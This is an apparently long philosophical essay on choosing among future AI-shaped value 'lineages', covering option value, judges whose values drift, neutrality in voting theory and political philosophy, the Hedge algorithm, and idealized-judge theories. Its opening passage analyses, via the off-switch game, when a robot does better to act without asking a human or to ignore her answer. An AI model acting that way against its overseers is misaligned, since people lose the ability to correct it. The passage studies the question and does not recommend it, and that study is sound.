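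Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, showed that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make asking worse than choosing now. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer will mislead him, because he mishears her or she is deceiving herself, he does better by booking without asking. Neth pointed out that for any nonzero chance of a misleading answer, a similar example exists in which Rob is confident enough not to ask.

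Founders who give A only a 0.4 chance have far more to gain from a second opinion than Rob does, so their position is much less delicate. Neth's distinction between deferring and learning matters more for them. If Rob defers, he has to do what Alice tells him, but if he only listens, he can still book the hotel after she says no. When her answers mislead him 2 percent of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40 because he would book the hotel regardless of her answer.

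The same holds for the judge of the lineages. Suppose she is right only 30 percent of the time and her errors fall evenly on the other three lineages. Founders who must obey her get 0.3, whereas founders who can ignore her get 0.4. So Good's theorem supports collecting her opinion, but not giving her the final decision. If founders try to keep that decision for themselves or their heirs, the heirs become the judge, and someone has to assess their soundness too.

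Neth was not much reassured by a robot that listens and then does what it had planned. Whether Rob ignores Alice depends on what he believed before he asked, which may be badly wrong. Founders who are wrongly convinced that A is best would likewise take a judge's vote for C as evidence that her judgment is unsound. They would keep the power to overrule her and use it when they should defer to her.

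A more basic difference between the game and the hedge is that Alice's preferences define success in the game, so she can go wrong only by choosing against them. A judge of lineages can also go wrong by applying bad values perfectly. The circularity argument is about this second kind of error, which the game leaves out. The game therefore fits the hedge well only if "good" means something like "what later people would endorse" and the judge speaks reliably for those people.

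### News that would change the decision

Economists have a rule for how long to delay an irreversible step. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, applied it to the loss of species, landscapes and ways of life, which is perhaps the closest parallel to a diversity hedge. He treated letting something disappear as an investment whose main return is the money people save by not preserving it. The investment makes sense only if its net value is greater than the option value of waiting minus the cost of waiting.

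Waiting is worthwhile only if the news might count against the investment. In one of Westeren's examples, someone is about to pay for a philosophy degree a week before the government may announce a 20 percent pay cut for tenured philosophers. It would be wise to wait. But if the rumour were of a pay rise instead, and the degree was already worth the fees, there would be no reason to wait. Similarly, founders who lean towards A gain nothing by waiting to learn that A is even better than they thought. Waiting helps only if they might learn that another lineage is better and could still act on it.

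Westeren advised preserving things that differ as much as possible, because if one landscape survives, a second one just like it adds little. For the same reason, A and three near copies of A would make a poor hedge.

He also distinguished between two kinds of bad news that could easily be confused in a diversity hedge. Later people may come to like different things, or they may discover that something was valuable all along. Either could be a reason to have kept a cliff or a forest, but the difference is crucial for the founders of a hedge. They gain what they were waiting for if the judge's verdict in fifty years reflects a discovery, but if it reflects a change of taste, they gain something only if they wanted later tastes to decide.

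### Help that arrives where it is least needed

So far, r has been a single number, but a debate about human extinction suggests that this may hide the worst problem. Some people are unsure whether humanity's future will be good but still want to prevent extinction, because survival leaves the choice to later generations, who will know more and could decide not to settle other planets.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accepted that humanity's survival has some option value because later people could decide whether to settle space, but argued that this value is fairly small. To decide against it, later people would have to understand the consequences of settling space, care enough to give it up, and coordinate well enough to stop everybody from going. People who could do all that would probably have settled space in a fairly decent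 way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures in which indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and those agents would not make the right decision if it were left to them.

A made-up example of theirs shows the effect. The numbers give the value of settling space, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
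| Preventing harm matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

If later agents can call off the project, the good ones will do so in the top row, which changes −10 to 0. The average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, but the −100 does not change. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value at 0.07 in a fuller model, where the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9.

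Lukas Gloor made a similar argument in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, a post about moral views that prioritize preventing bad things. He argued that leaving moral philosophy to later generations ensures that somebody acts on such views "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", because careful, modest altruists who are willing to change course would already have avoided most of the bad futures. He worried more about things going wrong by accident and passing a point of no return.

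The same problem could affect a hedge. Suppose a calm future and a grim one are equally likely, and the probability r that the judge is sound is 0.9 in the calm future and 0.1 in the grim one. The average r is 0.5, so the hedge is worth 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 from backing A now. But if three times as much depends on the choice in the grim future, and the founders weight r by the stakes, r falls to 0.3 and the hedge is worth only 0.31. Backing A is still worth 0.4 if A's chance of being good is the same in both futures.

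A judge must also be able to enforce her verdict. Recognizing the good lineage changes nothing if she cannot make the other three give up their shares. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who noted that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between their civilizations could make coordination very difficult. Lineages that had left for different stars would be equally hard to call back.

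Readers of that post asked whose choices the delay protects. One wrote that the argument from option value works best when the person making it is the one who will choose later, and that even then she might become selfish or corrupt. The same reader did not trust humanity as a whole to choose as he or she would, and gave the example of paperclip maximizers, imaginary AIs that want only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose they hold a "Long Reflection", some philosophers' name for a proposed period of moral deliberation before humanity does anything irreversible. The reader thought it "isn't exactly reassuring" if they spend it deciding whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead.

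Reflection can make a judge better at pursuing what she already cares about without making her care about the right things. In the model, reflection might raise the 0.8 without changing r.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who made these objections, still left some room for waiting. They thought option value would be larger for people whose uncertainty is mainly moral and who expect their views to change a lot if they reflect. That describes many of the people a diversity hedge is meant for. They don't doubt that later generations will be decent, but they don't know which decent view is right. Waiting gives much less to people who doubt that later judges will care about morality at all.

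Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argued that a later decider need not share people's values exactly. Someone who cares only about X could still gain by deferring to agents who care equally about X, Y and Z, if those agents know so much more that they produce more X anyway. This counts against the assumption that judges merely vote for their own side. If later agents do end up with quite different values, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected those values to be unrelated to ours far more often than directly opposed to them. If that makes unsound judges no worse than a lottery, the break-even value of r falls from 0.43 to about 0.27. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz warned that indifferent agents can do great harm through side effects, as in factory farming.

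Gloor acknowledged that later people will know more about the world and might realize that the risks of failing to act are greater than they seem today. He also thought that there would still be some harm left to prevent after a long reflection. So he gave option value real but not overwhelming weight.

The comparison with extinction is also limited, because extinction leaves no later people to do harm, whereas the alternative to a diversity hedge is to give A everything, and there is a 0.6 probability that A is not the good lineage. If A then turns out to be terrible, there will be no judge and no other lineage to turn to. The objection therefore gives founders a reason to estimate r separately for the futures they fear most. It gives them a reason to hurry only if keeping the rival lineages makes those futures more likely, for instance because one might attack the rest.

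### Judges whose values drift

One reader of the post on option value remarked that "option value also entails option disvalue". Keeping a choice open lets later people make a better decision than the founders would have, or a worse one. If the founders wait longer, the judge will have more evidence, but her office's values will also have had more time to change.

These effects pull in opposite directions, as another set of invented numbers shows. An unsound judge still picks the good lineage with probability 0.1.

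| Years before the judge chooses | Probability that the judge is sound | Probability that a sound judge picks the good lineage | Value of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

In this example, waiting 25 years is better than choosing at once or waiting 50. After 100 years, the judge's office has drifted so far that the founders would have done better to choose A at the start, even though the evidence is better than ever.

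Real founders could not fill in the second column so easily, because a judge whose values have improved looks much like one whose values have decayed. Either way, she disagrees with the founders who appointed her. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observed that people at every stage of moral change tend to find their own values obviously correct, and saw this as a reason to be more morally uncertain than feels natural. That is a good reason not to count every disagreement as decay, but it doesn't help the founders identify which disagreements to welcome.

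The lineages themselves may cause some of the drift. Westeren discussed the philosopher Brian Barry's worry that people who grow up with astroturf, plastic trees and electronic birds might learn to be satisfied with them. In the same way, a judge who grows up under B may come to like whatever B provides. If all the judges adapt like this, each will vote for her own lineage, and the hedge will have lost its value by the time anyone uses it. Westeren doubted that people adapt so completely. Under repressive governments, many go on valuing forbidden activities and ways of life even when they suffer greatly for it. But an AI lineage with fifty years to shape its people might do so more thoroughly than any government has.

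Letting judges postpone the decision creates another problem. Each judge may want to leave it to her immediate successor, who will know more and have only slightly different values. But if each successor reasons the same way, the choice may eventually fall to somebody whose values the early judges would have found appalling. A judge who foresees this may choose immediately, before the useful evidence has arrived. The founders could prevent both mistakes by fixing the date in advance, but then a judge would have to decide on that date even if she had good reason to ask for ten more years.

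## What it could mean for a selector to be neutral

Founders who doubt that they can recognize a sound judge might look for a neutral one instead. A football referee doesn't need to know which team deserves to win, and perhaps a selector could choose among lineages without knowing which deserves to be chosen. But people use "neutral" for several properties, and a selector can have some without having others. So anyone who calls a selector neutral needs to say in what respect and between which candidates.

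### Blind to names

The simplest sense comes from voting theory, where a rule is neutral if the candidates' names make no difference to the result. Suppose A wins an election, and then every voter swaps A and B on the ballot and changes nothing else. Under a neutral rule, B must now win. A rule that lets A win all ties is therefore not neutral. The matching condition for voters is anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same when any two voters trade ballots. Giving the founders two votes each would violate it.

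With only two candidates, these conditions almost determine the voting rule. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies both of them, always gives a verdict (even if it is a tie), and responds to votes in the right direction, so that one extra vote for A breaks a tie in A's favour. WhyDoMath's *Generalizing Majority Rule* explains the two equality conditions as meaning that only the number of votes matters, not who casts them or which candidate receives them.

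The main step of the proof shows that an even split must produce a tie. Suppose two voters favour A, two favour B, and the rule picks A. If all four change sides, neutrality requires B to win. But each candidate still has two votes, so anonymity requires A to win again. Both requirements can hold only if the result is a tie. One more vote for A must then break the tie, and further votes for A cannot undo the win, so the candidate with more votes always wins.

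If the founders had only lineages A and B and accepted May's conditions, those conditions would determine the voting rule, but the founders would still have to decide who votes. With more lineages the result weakens. *Theory May*, a computer-checkable version of the proof, notes that May considered only two alternatives and uses an extension to larger numbers by the economist Amartya Sen. The extension relies on a stricter kind of neutrality: if voters rank A against B exactly as they rank C against D, the group has to rank both pairs the same way. *Theory May* proves that this implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's ranking of A and B cannot depend on what voters think of C. A rule can ignore the lineages' names without meeting that condition.

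### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose 25 voters rank lineages A, B and C as follows:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 8 | C | B | A |

Under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, A wins with 9 votes against 8 for B and 8 for C. Under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 28 points against 26 for C and 21 for A. If the voters compare the lineages two at a time, C wins because it beats both A and B by 13 votes to 12.

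All three rules are anonymous and neutral, so founders who insist on both conditions can still get any of the three lineages by choosing the rule. They can even get A, which loses head-to-head votes to B by 16 to 9 and to C by 13 to 12.

The result also depends on which lineages are candidates, and removing one that had no chance of winning can change which of the others wins. If B dies out before the vote and its supporters move to their next choice, C beats A and wins under plurality. If A dies out instead, C beats B and wins under the Borda count, even though A was in last place and the voters have not changed their minds about B and C.

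Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, shows that this trouble is hard to avoid. Suppose there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order. According to one version of the theorem, no rule based only on those rankings can always give a verdict, treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, follow the voters when they are unanimous, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. (In place of equal treatment of voters, Arrow's own version only forbids a dictator.) Pairwise majority voting comes close, but it can produce a cycle instead of a verdict, as it did for voters X, Y and Z in Condorcet's puzzle.

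So the founders have to give something up, and economists have proposed different options. Dasgupta and Maskin limited the range of preferences that voters may have. They showed that if any rule meets a list of conditions on that range, including resistance to strategic voting, it must be majority rule, which elects C in the example. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argued instead that Arrow's independence condition is unjustifiably strong, and that a modified version is compatible with May's conditions. That talk drew on a paper about Borda's rule, which elects B in the example. Both approaches treat voters and candidates equally, so founders who care only about equal treatment have no reason to prefer either.

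### Procedure, aim, effect and treatment

Political philosophers usually mean something richer by neutrality. They ask whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, or "conceptions of the good". Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, wanted to answer the suspicion that his liberal theory of justice is "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism", and he distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Klosko points out in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society* that Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory.

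A procedure is neutral in the strictest sense if people can justify it without appealing to any moral values. No judge of lineages could meet this standard, because any reason for appointing her would appeal to something worth having, such as fairness or accuracy. A weaker version allows appeals to values that all sides share, such as giving everyone a hearing, and is achievable if they really do share them. Klosko objected that Rawls gave no evidence that people in liberal societies agree on the ideas he treated as common ground, and that citizens who all believe in "free and equal" persons may mean different things by it. After fifty years apart, the people of four lineages might have even less in common.

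Rawls proposed a seemingly neutral way to reach agreement, which is to ask what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. But Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, noted that people can disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil and about how much that imaginary choice should count.

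Neutrality of aim is easier to achieve. A judge has it if she isn't trying to help any particular lineage. The judge who counts length of life could have it, since she may not mind whether A or C keeps people alive longest, but nobody else can see her aims.

Patten argued in *Liberal Neutrality* that neutral intentions are not enough. Suppose a government makes the majority religion official because this will strengthen respect for the state. Even if the ministers have no opinion on whether the religion is true and no wish to spread it for its own sake, they give it a privilege that other religions lack. Similarly, a judge might give everything to A because A has the largest army and would fight any other verdict. She may have nothing against B, C and D, but their supporters probably wouldn't call her neutral.

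Neutrality of effect requires a policy to leave rival conceptions of the good equally successful. Patten pointed out that hardly any policy does, including ordinary liberal ones. When people are free to live as they like, boring and unpopular ways of life lose followers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality usually mention this version only to set it aside. A selector that gives everything to one lineage fails this standard by design. A permanent equal division among lineages comes closer to meeting it but involves no selection.

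Patten proposed neutrality of treatment as an alternative. It depends on what a policy gives each side, regardless of the policy's reasons or results. In his example, a town lets any group book a public field for the sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball but only a handful want to play cricket, so the cricketers can't get a proper game together. The policy helps softball far more than cricket, but it is neutral in treatment because the town offers both groups the same thing.

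Founders could treat lineages neutrally in this sense by giving all four the same resources for fifty years, the same access to the judge and the same deadline. Patten recognized that this requires a way to measure help other than by its results, and for lineages the choice of measure could matter a lot. Equal land would suit a lineage whose people farm, while equal computing power would suit one made up mostly of digital minds.

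### Neutral between which candidates?

A selector can be neutral between some values while excluding others. Patten thought neutrality always has a limited domain like this. He derived neutrality from another value, a fair opportunity for people to live by their own conceptions of the good, so it doesn't extend to conceptions that would deny others the same opportunity. Someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a conception would be asking the state to protect his freedom by taking away other people's.

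This answers one part of the circularity argument. Critics often look for the values behind a supposedly neutral standard and treat finding them as a refutation. Patten admits from the start that his account rests on a value that not everybody shares. He compares it to the United States staying out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. The reason is partisan, but the United States is still neutral between the two.

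Neutrality based on a value cannot persuade anyone who rejects that value. If D's people are never allowed to leave, the founders may exclude D for that reason and still treat A, B and C evenly. D's supporters will say, correctly, that the founders have taken sides against D.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a different restriction. Perfectionists think that the state may promote good ways of life, and they generally reject state neutrality. But according to the encyclopedia, they could accept a version that requires the state to be neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse. A judge who followed this principle would first have to use her own judgement to work out which lineages are better than others, and would then be neutral only among those she could not rank.

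Whether a selector should be neutral may depend on what people disagree about. Robinson imagined an AI system making decisions for people who disagree. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, and the AI should look for a fair compromise. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the AI should treat their opinions as evidence, and if it already knows the cinema is closed, it has no reason to give Alice's belief any weight. Moral disagreement is harder because researchers have proposed treating it in both ways, and also simply applying a moral theory or principle.

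The same uncertainty affects a hedge. If no lineage is really better than another, the founders might want to give them all equal standing permanently. If one is better, equal standing makes sense only until the evidence shows which.

### A selector that starts with no favourite

Computer scientists have a method that treats all the candidates equally at the start and then shifts influence towards those that do well. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published it in 1997 as the Hedge algorithm. It suits somebody who has to rely on several advisers or strategies without knowing which is best. With eight lineages and 200 yearly rounds, it would work like this:

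1. Give each lineage the same weight.
2. Each year, divide influence among the lineages in proportion to their weights.
3. At the end of the year, give each lineage a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst).
4. Multiply each lineage's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss and η is a fixed number that sets how fast the weights change.
5. Go back to step 2.

A suitable value of η here is about 0.29, so a lineage with a loss of 1 keeps three quarters of its weight. If C has a loss of 0 in the first year and the other seven each have a loss of 1, C's share of influence rises from 12.5 percent to 16 percent. A single good year doesn't change much, but the effects of successive good years multiply.

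The standard way to evaluate such a method is by its regret. This is the difference between the average loss of the changing mixture and the average loss of whichever single lineage turns out, looking back, to have done best. With N lineages and T rounds, a well-chosen η guarantees that

average regret ≤ √(ln N / (2T)).

For N = 8 and T = 200, this is about 0.072. If the best lineage has an average loss of 0.30, the mixture's average loss is at most about 0.37. The guarantee holds wherever the losses come from, even if an opponent picks them to make the mixture do badly.

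Nobody has to guess the best lineage in advance, and a moderately bad guess would do limited damage. If the founders started the best lineage with an eightieth of the total weight instead of an eighth, and adjusted η to suit, the bound after 200 rounds would rise only from 0.072 to about 0.105.

A bias in the losses does not. Suppose the founders could measure loss either by how many people die young or by how many leave, and that the lineages have these average losses, the same every year:

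| Measure of loss | C | D | Each of the other six | Share of influence after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | C has 99.7 percent |
| Departures | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | D has 99.7 percent |

Both rows have the same algorithm, equal start and history of the world, but the two measures produce different winners. So Hedge is a judge, and the measure of loss is its standard. The guarantee of low regret doesn't help the founders choose between the measures, because regret is calculated from whichever loss they chose. Low regret in early deaths would do little to reassure someone who thinks the founders should have counted departures.

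The guarantee also only compares the mixture with the losses that people recorded for each lineage. If C behaves well while it controls an eighth of the world and badly once it controls most of it, the founders can't tell from the early records what would have happened under C's rule. They also need a loss for every lineage every year, including those with almost no influence left. And because no loss can exceed 1, they have to fit disasters and ordinary disappointments on the same scale, where an average regret of 0.072 is enormous if 1 stands for the destruction of everything.

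### Approximating neutrality in AI systems

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI systems cannot be completely neutral on political questions, even in theory. The idea of neutrality favours values such as tolerance, and the middle ground between left and right is itself a political position. Doing nothing also tends to help whichever side is stronger. No one can fully check whether a system is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. They also described technical obstacles, such as biased training data and the randomness of language models, which can make a particular answer lean one way even if the system is balanced on average.

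They didn't conclude that developers should stop trying. They borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they described eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | People may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The system gives a related reply without answering | The reply can frustrate people, or hint at a view |
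| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody has to decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The answer carries a label describing its bias | The biased answer may still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same kind of answer, whoever they are | The system can't adapt to personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own bias | People hear less from the other side |
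| System transparency | Developers disclose the system's overall biases | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases coexist | People may face contradictions and unsafe systems |

Several of these would work badly for a judge of lineages. A judge who refuses to give a verdict leaves the shares as they are, which favors whichever lineage is ahead. Reflective neutrality is possible when each person has a separate conversation, but the judge cannot tell A's supporters that A has won and B's supporters that B has. Transparency would work better, because if she publishes her standard and her reasons, people can at least see what values she has applied.

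Neutrality through diversity is the technique closest to a diversity hedge. It requires the variance between different systems' answers to the same question to exceed some threshold. Eight terrible systems could meet that requirement if their answers differed enough. The technique also relies on users being able to compare the systems or choose among them, which is easier when they want an answer to a question than when one lineage is about to receive everything. Fisher and colleagues thought that a balanced collection of systems did not yet exist, because most models leaned towards liberal views.

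They also tested how models that were current in early 2025 handled different kinds of questions. On political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its responses. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21 percent of its responses, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8 percent. GPT-4o also refused all the harmful political questions, while R1 did not refuse 83 percent of them.

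For questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, the researchers wanted direct answers with no attempt at balance. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its responses and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent, both of which counted against it. So the researchers faulted the same balanced style that suits a question about taxes. That seems reasonable, but it means they had already decided where neutrality applies, much as Patten did. They acknowledged that their choice of desired responses was subjective.

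GPT-4o came closest overall to what the researchers wanted, but it was also the model they used to label the responses, including its own. Two people checked a sample of 15 responses from each dataset and agreed with the labels 75 percent of the time. That leaves enough room for error that small differences between the models mean little, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o favoured itself.

### What "more neutral" can mean

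Even a supporter of A could agree that the judge who counts length of life is more neutral between the four lineages than the judge loyal to A. Swapping the records of A and C could change the first judge's verdict, but never the loyal judge's.

This suggests a rough test, which is to list for each judge the lineages that could win given some record that might realistically turn up. If one judge's list includes everything on another's and more, she is more neutral in that respect. The records have to be realistic because a biased standard can look open to everybody. In one of Patten's examples, a town builds an expensive lacrosse facility with public money, and supporters tell the people who object that anyone is welcome to take up lacrosse. Similarly, if a judge promises to choose whichever lineage has the best record at something that only A's people do, only A will be on her list, even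 though she never mentions A.

The test is often inconclusive. Plurality, the Borda count and pairwise comparison can each elect any lineage, so the test cannot rank them. Someone may still prefer one of these rules because it makes better use of second choices or because voters can understand it, but neither reason concerns neutrality.

Being more neutral also doesn't make a selector more likely to be right. A lottery among four lineages doesn't depend on their names, isn't meant to help any of them, and gives each the same chance, but it is still a worse bet than backing A today. Founders most need a judge to be biased towards good lineages, and a perfectly neutral selector would not have that bias.

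Neutrality is more useful for getting people to accept a judge. Supporters of B, C and D have an obvious reason to reject a judge loyal to A, but less reason to reject one who gives all four lineages the same hearing and could pick any of them, even if they would have preferred a different standard.

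## Judges defined by their qualities

The founders might list the qualities of a good judge, such as knowledge, patience and freedom from prejudice, and look for somebody who has them instead of looking for a neutral judge. If they can recognize those qualities without first deciding which lineage is best, they avoid the circularity. Philosophers have taken the same approach to art, pleasure and morality, and some plans for advanced AI rely on it.

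### Hume's true judges

In his late essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume looked for a rule that could reconcile people's conflicting feelings about art, or at least confirm one feeling and condemn another. He did not want to assume that beauty is a property of the work itself, so he turned to critics. In his account, a true judge has strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience in comparing works, and no prejudice, and the standard of taste is whatever such judges agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* complains that philosophers concentrate too much on this essay and lose sight of how it fits the rest of his thought.

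The usual complaint, as Searle (2017) summarized it, is that this is circular. People ask the critics whether a work is good. They identify a real critic by checking for the five qualities, but they check for those qualities by seeing whether she approves of good works.

Peter Kivy tried to break the circle in an essay of 1967. According to Searle, he argued that not all five qualities involve it, though he conceded that practice and comparison do, because both assume some aesthetic knowledge already. (A critic can practise for years on bad novels, so somebody has to say which novels are worth the practice.)

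Delicacy is probably the easiest quality to test on its own. Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste the same barrel of wine. Both think it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The key shows that both men could taste what other people missed, without anyone having to decide whether the wine was good. The founders could set a similar test by hiding a famine in the appendices of an invented lineage's record and seeing which candidates find it. But a candidate might find every famine in the archive and not mind any of them. The test also wouldn't show how much hunger should count against great music, just as the key does not show that leather spoils wine.

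Prejudice is harder to test for without taking sides. Swapping the names on two records will expose a candidate who favors A regardless of its record, but it won't settle whether a strong dislike of societies that forbid people to leave is a prejudice or an insight. D's supporters and critics would disagree about that.

Hume also noted, near the start of the essay, that people who recommend a virtue do little more than repeat what its name implies, since a word like "charity" already expresses approval. "Wise" and "unprejudiced" work the same way. Supporters of all four lineages could agree that the judge should be wise, and discover only when they met the candidates that they meant different things by the word.

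Kivy's answer is therefore only partial. Founders can test a candidate's perception and reasoning without ranking the lineages, but those tests reveal little about whether she has good values. To identify qualities that would reveal more, people must rely on their own values.

### Judges who have tried both

The University of Warwick's *ph133 week 10 handout 1* compares Hume's requirement of comparison with John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. Mill thought one pleasure was more valuable than another if almost everybody who knew both preferred it. The main qualification for his judges is experience of both, which anyone can check. The founders could fill a panel with people who had lived ten years with A and ten with B.

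Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures give them up for the lower. He argued that they had lost the capacity for the higher ones. That may be true of some, but the same argument lets a lover of poetry dismiss anyone who has tried both and prefers drinking.

The founders could do a little better by having half the panel live with A first and the other half with B first. If 80 percent of each half prefers whichever lineage it lived with last, the panel's preferences reflect recent habit. If both halves prefer A, habit is a less likely explanation, although A might still be like a drug that people prefer whenever they take it.

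Roderick Firth proposed a much more idealized judge in 1952. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines everything vividly, has no personal stake, feels no particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. For Firth, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. His definition uses no moral words, so it seems to avoid the difficulty with "wise", but someone still had to choose the observer's qualities. A calm person may see things that an angry person misses, but may also overlook an injustice that the angry person would notice. The facts alone do not settle which of them to trust.

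The founders also have no ideal observer to appoint. They would have to guess which real candidate came closest, and whether being closer to the ideal on each quality would bring her verdicts closer to the ideal observer's. A candidate who knows nearly everything but has a slight bias towards A could be a worse judge than one who knows much less and has no such bias.

The University of Warwick handout asks whether, on Hume's view, the link between beauty and the judges' pleasure is a discovery or a definition. The answer to the same question about goodness matters a great deal to the case for keeping diverse AI values as a hedge.

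### A good watch and the right time

If there are moral facts that do not depend on what anybody thinks, a judge's qualities are evidence that she will find them. David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" uses the example of telling the time. People who want to know the time do well to ask somebody with a good watch, meaning one that keeps to the actual time. The time would be the same if every watch stopped. In principle, founders could assess judges in the same way, by how reliably they identify moral facts that are true whatever the judges say.

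It would still be hard to check a judge's reliability in practice, because nobody has an independent moral standard to test her against, and a judge who does well on easy cases may fail on hard ones. But there would at least be a fact about how reliable she was.

A rival view, idealizing subjectivism, holds that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of improvement, such as learning all the facts. Enoch objects that such views cannot justify idealization by comparing it to consulting a good watch. We trust a good watch because it matches the time, which does not depend on the watch. On these views, the improved self's attitudes make things valuable, so there is no independent value for them to match. Enoch therefore asks why anyone should care what the improved self thinks.

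A real judge could still make mistakes on this view, since she is not the idealized person. Once the founders have chosen an idealization, they can estimate how likely she is to agree with it. But the probability r that she is sound may vary with the idealization. If r were 0.8 by one and 0.2 by another, the hedge in the earlier model would be worth 0.66 by the first and 0.24 by the second, and the founders would have no independent fact to help them choose between those values. Their 0.4 for lineage A would depend on the idealization in the same way.

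### Three ways to choose an idealization

One philosopher who had long treated idealizing subjectivism as his best guess has explained why that choice is so hard. He began with an easy case, in which Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Here idealization only corrects a factual mistake. If people's values were written down somewhere inside them, like the goal of an imaginary machine built to make paperclips, factual corrections would be enough. But human values are a tangle of desires, habits and principles that often conflict, and an idealization has to make them coherent. The procedure for doing this could come from three places.

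A judge could be defined by its qualities, without reference to the person's own attitudes. The most attractive such quality is full information, since somebody who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world. But a mind that could hold all the facts would hardly be human. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and called it "galaxy Joe". It shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny mirrored machines computing something no human could understand. "I guess you could say it's kind of like happiness," it tells him, but it doubts that the thing is conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

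Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the same process, but not whether the process would help him see something precious or replace him with an alien. Full information might also fail to produce a single answer, because someone who reads the same books and has the same experiences in a different order might end up with different values. And if people cannot learn what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, it is hard to see how they could learn it from all of them.

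The person could instead be idealized by whatever procedure she now approves of. But people are often as confused about how to reflect as about what to value. Telling them to use the procedure they prefer may be like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by voting under the best rule.

It also gives preferences about procedure an authority that other preferences lack. Suppose Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she did not want this. Most people would want the wish to override the desire, but it is not obvious why a desire should take priority merely because it is about another desire. If Harriet's present view of how she should reflect is final, she cannot be mistaken about it, even if she wants to freeze her beliefs tomorrow and learn nothing more.

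The remaining possibility is to use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized. This is circular unless something else first settles how to idealize her. Requiring that the idealized person approve of the procedure that produced her does not help much, because brainwashing could pass this test. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might approve of having been brainwashed.

Checking each step leaves open how much thinking and checking is enough. Ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step, but there would always be a case for a hundred copies, a million years, or another layer of checking. This is a problem for a procedure whose result is supposed to define what is right, though not much of one for a person with limited time, who could stop once the process was clearly better than her present judgement.

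### Insight or mind-hacking

The same philosopher described a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would call it the truth about how to live. Which version of her should decide whether an idealization should include reading the book?

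One suggestion is to distrust persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. If Bob is such a fiery speaker that he can convince people of anything, their agreement is weak evidence that he is right. But people also grow attached to whatever town they grew up in, and few regard this as a defect in their values. And some harmful messages persuade people only because of their content, so the test would miss them.

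This makes it harder to tell whether a judge who lives with a lineage has merely adapted to it. If she prized solitude before spending ten years with B and now prefers crowds, she may have learned something about company or only got used to it. If there are moral facts, one of these descriptions may be correct even if nobody can tell which. If idealized attitudes constitute value, the answer depends on whether the idealization includes ten years with B, and the founders have to decide that themselves.

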